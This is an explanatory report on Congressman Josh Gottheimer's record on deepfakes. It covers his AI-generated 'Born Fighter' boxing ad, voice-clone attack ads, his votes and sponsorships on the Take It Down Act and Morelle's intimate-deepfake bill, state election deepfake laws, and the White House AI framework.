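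Even when people notice a label, it may not make the content less persuasive. FedScoop cited a Stanford experiment with about 1,500 people in which AI labels changed what participants believed about who wrote a message but not how persuasive they found it. This is less worrying for deepfakes than for written arguments, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, but a video of a mayor taking a bribe is much less convincing once viewers know that AI made it.

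Supporters reply that labels can be useful even if they do not stop criminals. Liccardo called the bill "an essential tool in a much larger toolbox." Many people who post AI images are joking, advertising or not thinking about it, and they will not bother to remove a label that the generator adds automatically. A platform could then flag millions of these files without anyone inspecting each one, and a reporter could check a suspicious picture in seconds.

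This is a good argument for labels on social media, but labels do little for victims of voice-cloning scams, who have no file to check during a live phone call. Gottheimer also overstated the benefits when he said labels would let people "tell fact from fabrication," because an accurate diagram made with AI would carry a label and a real video with a false caption would not.

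## Using a real person's likeness in election ads and sexual images

Gottheimer's most visible use of AI was a television ad in his campaign for governor of New Jersey. His record on sexual deepfakes is thinner. He cosponsored one bill against them and missed the House vote on the law that Congress eventually passed.

### The boxing ad

In April 2025 Gottheimer was one of six candidates in the Democratic primary. His ad, "Born Fighter," showed a muscular version of him boxing Donald Trump in front of a crowd. Other images showed him as a boy in boxing gloves and as an adult wearing a glove next to Bill Clinton and Barack Obama. The fight never took place, and he never posed that way with the two former presidents.

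AI generated about 80 percent of the ad, according to Blackburn and Fox's *New Jersey's new and controversial frontier in campaign advertising* (2025). The rest included real pictures from Gottheimer's years as a Clinton speechwriter. A small notice at the start read "AI generated imagery," and the ad closed with "AI generated. Tax cuts are real." Viewers could not tell from either notice which images were fake.

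NBC News reported that the campaign was spending millions of dollars to air the ad. Gottheimer had accepted public matching funds, which capped his primary spending at $8.7 million, so the ad took up a large share of his budget. Blackburn and Fox wrote that no campaign had ever spent as much on an AI-based ad.

The campaign did not answer when asked which images were fake and why Gottheimer had used AI. A spokesman said only that he was using "every tool in the toolbox" against Trump's policies. In an interview for The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Candidates for NJ governor are using AI in their ads*, Gottheimer called the ad a "creative way" to show he was not afraid of Trump and said its use of AI was "very, very clear." His campaign also confirmed that another photo of him with Clinton, without the glove, was genuine.

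Sarah Shugars, who studies political communication at Rutgers University, partly agreed with him. Shugars compared the ad to a political cartoon and thought the boxing match was obviously AI-generated, but said viewers could not tell whether the other images were real. Jim Samuel, also at Rutgers, found the ad funny but doubted it would persuade anyone. Micah Rasmussen of Rider University thought it could work even on people who knew it was fake, because they would still see Gottheimer as someone who could take on Trump.

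If Rasmussen is right, a disclaimer corrects what viewers believe about the event but doesn't change the impression the campaign wanted the ad to leave. That argument is hard to test. Gottheimer lost the primary in June, but one ad among many cannot explain that result.

### Reality, consent, deception and disclosure

People debating AI ads often conflate four questions: whether the person shown is real, whether they consented, whether the ad would deceive a viewer, and whether it discloses its use of AI.

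Gottheimer obviously consented to the use of his own face in his ad, but there is no sign that Trump, Clinton or Obama consented to the use of theirs. Neither Clinton nor Obama was publicly supporting his campaign. Blackburn and Fox noted that he did not necessarily need their permission. There is a good reason to leave consent out of the rules on political ads, since few politicians would agree to appear in an ad that attacks or mocks them.

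Almost nobody would believe the boxing match was real. The picture with Clinton and Obama is more of a problem because it is plausible. Gottheimer worked for Clinton, and a viewer could easily take the picture as a sign that both men backed him. The ad disclosed its use of AI, but a single small notice does not help much when an ad mixes real and fake pictures. The metadata label in his later Spot the Fakes Act would not have helped television viewers either, since they never see the file.

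Lou Greenwald, the Democratic majority leader of the New Jersey Assembly, led the push for the state's proposed rules on AI ads. He told Blackburn and Fox that an ad must clearly identify the AI and that the campaign must not use AI to distort a person's position for its own gain. He thought Gottheimer's ad met both standards.

He also approved of an ad by Bill Spadea, a former radio host running in the Republican primary. The ad used AI to imitate the voice of Spadea's opponent Jack Ciattarelli reading criticism of Trump that Ciattarelli had written in 2015. A faint on-screen notice said that the quotes were real and the voice was AI. Ciattarelli's campaign was outraged. Spadea's campaign manager replied that Ciattarelli did not dispute the words, only the use of a voice to highlight them.

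That reply leaves out the tone, which Spadea's campaign chose. Samuel pointed out that tone carries meaning. It also leaves out that the ad did not mention the statement was about ten years old. A viewer who missed the notice would believe that a recording of Ciattarelli attacking Trump existed. Spadea's ad was therefore more deceptive than Gottheimer's boxing match, even though Ciattarelli's words were real and the match never happened. The picture with Clinton and Obama is a closer comparison.

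Other campaigns have since used Spadea's method. In March 2026 the National Republican Senatorial Committee used AI to show James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, reading his old social media posts aloud, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections*.

### What the law required of the ad

Gottheimer's notice was small, but New Jersey law did not require him to disclose anything. The state Assembly had passed a 2024 bill to ban deceptive deepfakes in the 90 days before an election, but the bill had stalled in the state Senate. The FCC had proposed a federal disclosure rule for political ads in 2024 but had not finalized it.

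New Jersey still had no direct rule on AI images in political ads a year later, according to Biryukov's *Campaign mailer in House race spawns accusations of AI manipulation* (2026). In May 2026, two Assembly committees unanimously approved a bill that would impose fines for election deepfakes without a disclaimer. The bill had no counterpart in the state Senate, and the full Assembly had not voted on it.

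The mailer in Biryukov's report illustrates the purpose of such a rule. An outside group sent voters a picture of Rebecca Bennett, a Democrat running for Tom Kean Jr.'s seat in Congress, smiling among officers in riot gear. The caption said she was "standing for ICE," the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bennett did oppose abolishing ICE, so the picture had some basis in her views, but the scene was probably fake, and she said it did not look like her. A more realistic fake could have fooled people, unlike a picture of a boxing match with the president.

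Campaigns could fake pictures of their opponents long before AI. Ben Dworkin of Rowan University reminded Biryukov of a 1950 composite photograph that appeared to show Senator Millard Tydings talking with a former Communist Party leader and contributed to Tydings's defeat. AI has mainly made these pictures faster and cheaper to produce.

### His statements on election deepfakes

Gottheimer has said very little about election deepfakes and does not appear to have sponsored or cosponsored a bill specifically about them. He had an obvious chance to raise the subject in fall 2024, when he announced an "Election Integrity Strategy."

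On September 30, 2024, in Fort Lee, Gottheimer proposed a bill against threats to election workers and another to let states spend federal election grants on polling place security. He also promoted a pledge, made with Nebraska Republican Don Bacon, to respect the result of the presidential election. His speech, included in his office's *Ahead of the Election, Gottheimer Announces Two New Bills* (2024), condemned people who spread "fear and misinformation" but did not mention AI or deepfakes.

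A second event followed in Hackensack on November 1, after someone set fire to ballot boxes in Washington and Oregon. Gottheimer announced a bill to make destroying a ballot box a federal crime with a sentence of up to 20 years, according to Blackburn's *Gottheimer announces bill, other pushes to protect poll workers, election safety* (2024). InsiderNJ's *Gottheimer Mounts Election Integrity Strategy* lists the other measures from that day, which also concern the physical safety of voters, workers and ballots. His 2023 work with Bacon and the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, dealt with online disinformation but does not appear to have covered election deepfakes.

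Gottheimer took up AI and elections in 2026, but he focused on chatbots. On May 13 he and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote to the heads of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. They asked how the companies were handling political bias, misinformation and unreliable sources, according to *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026), from Lawler's office. Lawler and Gottheimer (2026) also asked the companies to promise in writing not to give less weight to official campaign and congressional websites when answering political questions, a request that favors politicians.

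The two men wrote again on July 7, this time to four federal agencies. In the letter, published by Mike Lawler's office (2026), they cited research from the 2024 election in which more than a third of AI answers to voters' questions were harmful or incomplete. They asked the agencies to prepare for "AI-driven threats to election integrity." That phrase could include deepfakes, but the letter does not mention them.

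### The Westfield case and Morelle's bill

In the Westfield High School case of October 2023, boys allegedly used an AI app to make fake nude images of female classmates. One of the girls, Francesca Mani, and her mother Dorota began campaigning for new laws. Westfield is in Kean's congressional district, not Gottheimer's.

Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, had introduced the bill they took up, the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act, in May 2023, five months before the Westfield case. When the Manis joined him to promote it in January 2024, Kean and Mikie Sherrill, then a New Jersey congresswoman, gave statements of support in his office's release, *Congressman Joe Morelle Takes Action to End AI Generated Deepfake Pornography* (2024). Gottheimer does not appear in the release. *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (2023), an entry on the private bill tracker FastDemocracy,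 lists him among 57 cosponsors but gives no date for his support.

The bill died in committee, and Morelle and Kean reintroduced it in March 2025. The *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) covers realistic sexual images of an identifiable person that were digitally created or altered. A victim could sue anyone who shared such an image knowing that the victim had not consented, or recklessly ignoring that possibility. The victim could recover the defendant's profits plus either actual losses or a fixed $150,000, and the court could order the defendant to stop showing the image. Consent would count only if the victim had signed a written agreement that described the image.

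Sharing an image, or threatening to share it, to harass or harm the victim would also be a federal crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. The maximum would rise to ten years if the image could reasonably be expected to facilitate violence or affect a government proceeding, including the running of an election. A sexual deepfake of a candidate might therefore bring a much longer sentence.

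The bill treats disclosure very differently from the proposed rules on campaign ads. A disclaimer saying that the victim took no part in making the image would be no defense. This makes sense because the harm does not depend on deception. A fake nude picture of a student can humiliate her even if everyone at her school knows it is fake. The main issue with these images is consent, which hardly matters for campaign ads.

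The 2025 bill has not had a vote. Bill Sponsor's *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act* (2025), last updated in January 2026, lists the bill's supporters only by party and state. Two are New Jersey Democrats, and Gottheimer could be one of them.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress passed a different bill, the Take It Down Act, introduced by Republicans Ted Cruz of Texas in the Senate and María Elvira Salazar of Florida in the House. Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, according to FastDemocracy (2025).

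The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a nonconsensual intimate image online, whether real or a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real one. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to cause harm or that the image did so, and the maximum sentence is two years. If the victim is a minor, they must show an intent to humiliate, harass or abuse the minor or to arouse someone sexually, and the maximum is three years. Threatening to publish an image is also a crime. The full text appears in the Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025).

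The Act also gave platforms that mainly host users' content a year to set up a system for victims to request the removal of images. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC can act against platforms that fail to comply.

The Take It Down Act does not let victims sue the person who posted the image. Morelle's bill would, but it would not require platforms to remove anything. A girl in Francesca Mani's position would probably want the Act first, because stopping the spread is urgent and a lawsuit takes months or years. Morelle's bill would help her more afterward, and she could sue without waiting for a prosecutor to take up her case.

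Neither measure makes it a crime just to create and keep an image. In the House debate, Gus Bilirakis, a Florida Republican, described a teacher who had used AI to make sexual images from students' yearbook photos, and said the Act would have criminalized the teacher's conduct "in full." The Act's new crimes are publishing such images and threatening to publish them, so his claim would be true only if the teacher had done either.

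Critics worry that people will use the Act to remove lawful images. The Act encourages platforms to remove too much, since they face enforcement if they wrongly leave an image up but no liability if they take one down in good faith. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, was one of two members to vote against it. He called it "ripe for abuse," according to CBS News' *New Jersey teen who was victim of deepfake pornography*. A year later, Massie's opponents ran an ad with deepfakes of him checking into a hotel and holding hands with two Democratic congresswomen. The Act would not cover those scenes, because they were suggestive but not sexually explicit.

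### How Gottheimer voted

The House passed the Take It Down Act 409 to 2 on April 28, 2025, the same day that Blackburn and Fox reported on the boxing ad. The Congressional Record lists Gottheimer among the 22 members who did not vote. Two other absent members put statements in the Record saying they would have voted yes, but no such statement from Gottheimer appears beside the vote.

He did not cosponsor the House version either. The official list of cosponsors in GovInfo's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes On Websites* (2025) goes through the day of the vote and includes New Jersey Republicans Kean, Chris Smith and Jeff Van Drew.

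Gottheimer's absence from the vote is weak evidence of his views. Three other New Jersey Democrats also missed it, including Sherrill, who was running for governor too and had publicly backed Morelle's bill. Every New Jersey member who was present voted yes, according to Fox's *How N.J.'s congressional delegation voted in April* (2025). Gottheimer had cosponsored a bill with a similar aim, and the Problem Solvers Caucus (2025), which he helped found, had endorsed the Act. He most likely supported it and was away that evening. But he deserves no credit for passing it, and the caucus's endorsement does not earn him any, since Brian Fitzpatrick and Tom Suozzi were its co-chairs by then.

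### State laws and the White House framework

States have written most of the rules on election deepfakes. By August 2026, 29 states regulated these deepfakes, according to Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law*. Oregon requires candidates to disclose AI in their ads. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year.

Courts have struck down laws in California and Hawaii for violating the First Amendment. Bans are especially vulnerable because political speech has very strong constitutional protection, and a ban on deceptive ads requires someone to decide which ads are deceptive. Disclosure rules are easier to defend because the candidate can still run the ad.

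Even a disclosure rule raises the question of how to treat obvious fakes. In July 2026, Oregon officials began investigating Jonathan Lockwood over ads from his run for Congress, including one of his opponent and the governor chasing children with glowing red eyes. He could face a fine of up to $10,000. Lockwood replied that nobody could mistake the ads for reality. Gottheimer could have made the same argument about his boxing match, but with his disclaimer, he probably would not have needed to in Oregon.

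Sexual deepfakes are now subject to both state and federal law. In April 2025, New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, signed a law setting criminal penalties for making or sharing nonconsensual deepfakes. The criminal part of the federal Take It Down Act does not limit other relevant laws.

The White House framework of March 20, 2026, called for a single national policy on AI. The argument for one is that following fifty sets of rules for the same product is expensive for AI companies, especially small ones, and could slow the United States in its competition with China. Gottheimer's own ad shows the problem on a small scale. To reach New Jersey voters, it ran in the New York and Philadelphia television markets, which cover parts of several states, so a campaign could face different rules for a single broadcast.

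Gottheimer objected to the framework's blocking of state laws, saying preemption made sense only if a "truly comprehensive" federal standard replaced what the states had built. He called the framework a "half-measure" and said voluntary standards would not be enough. In the full statement from his office, he also listed "enhanced protections against deepfakes" among the things the country still needed, without describing them or mentioning elections.

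A White House framework cannot cancel state laws by itself, so whether his objection applies to deepfakes depends on which state laws Congress would override. Victims of sexual deepfakes would still have the Take It Down Act if Congress overrode state laws on those images, but no federal rule would replace state laws on election deepfakes. House Democrats said before the 2026 midterms that they would push for a federal rule on election deepfakes in 2027 if they won the majority. Gottheimer has not publicly proposed his own.
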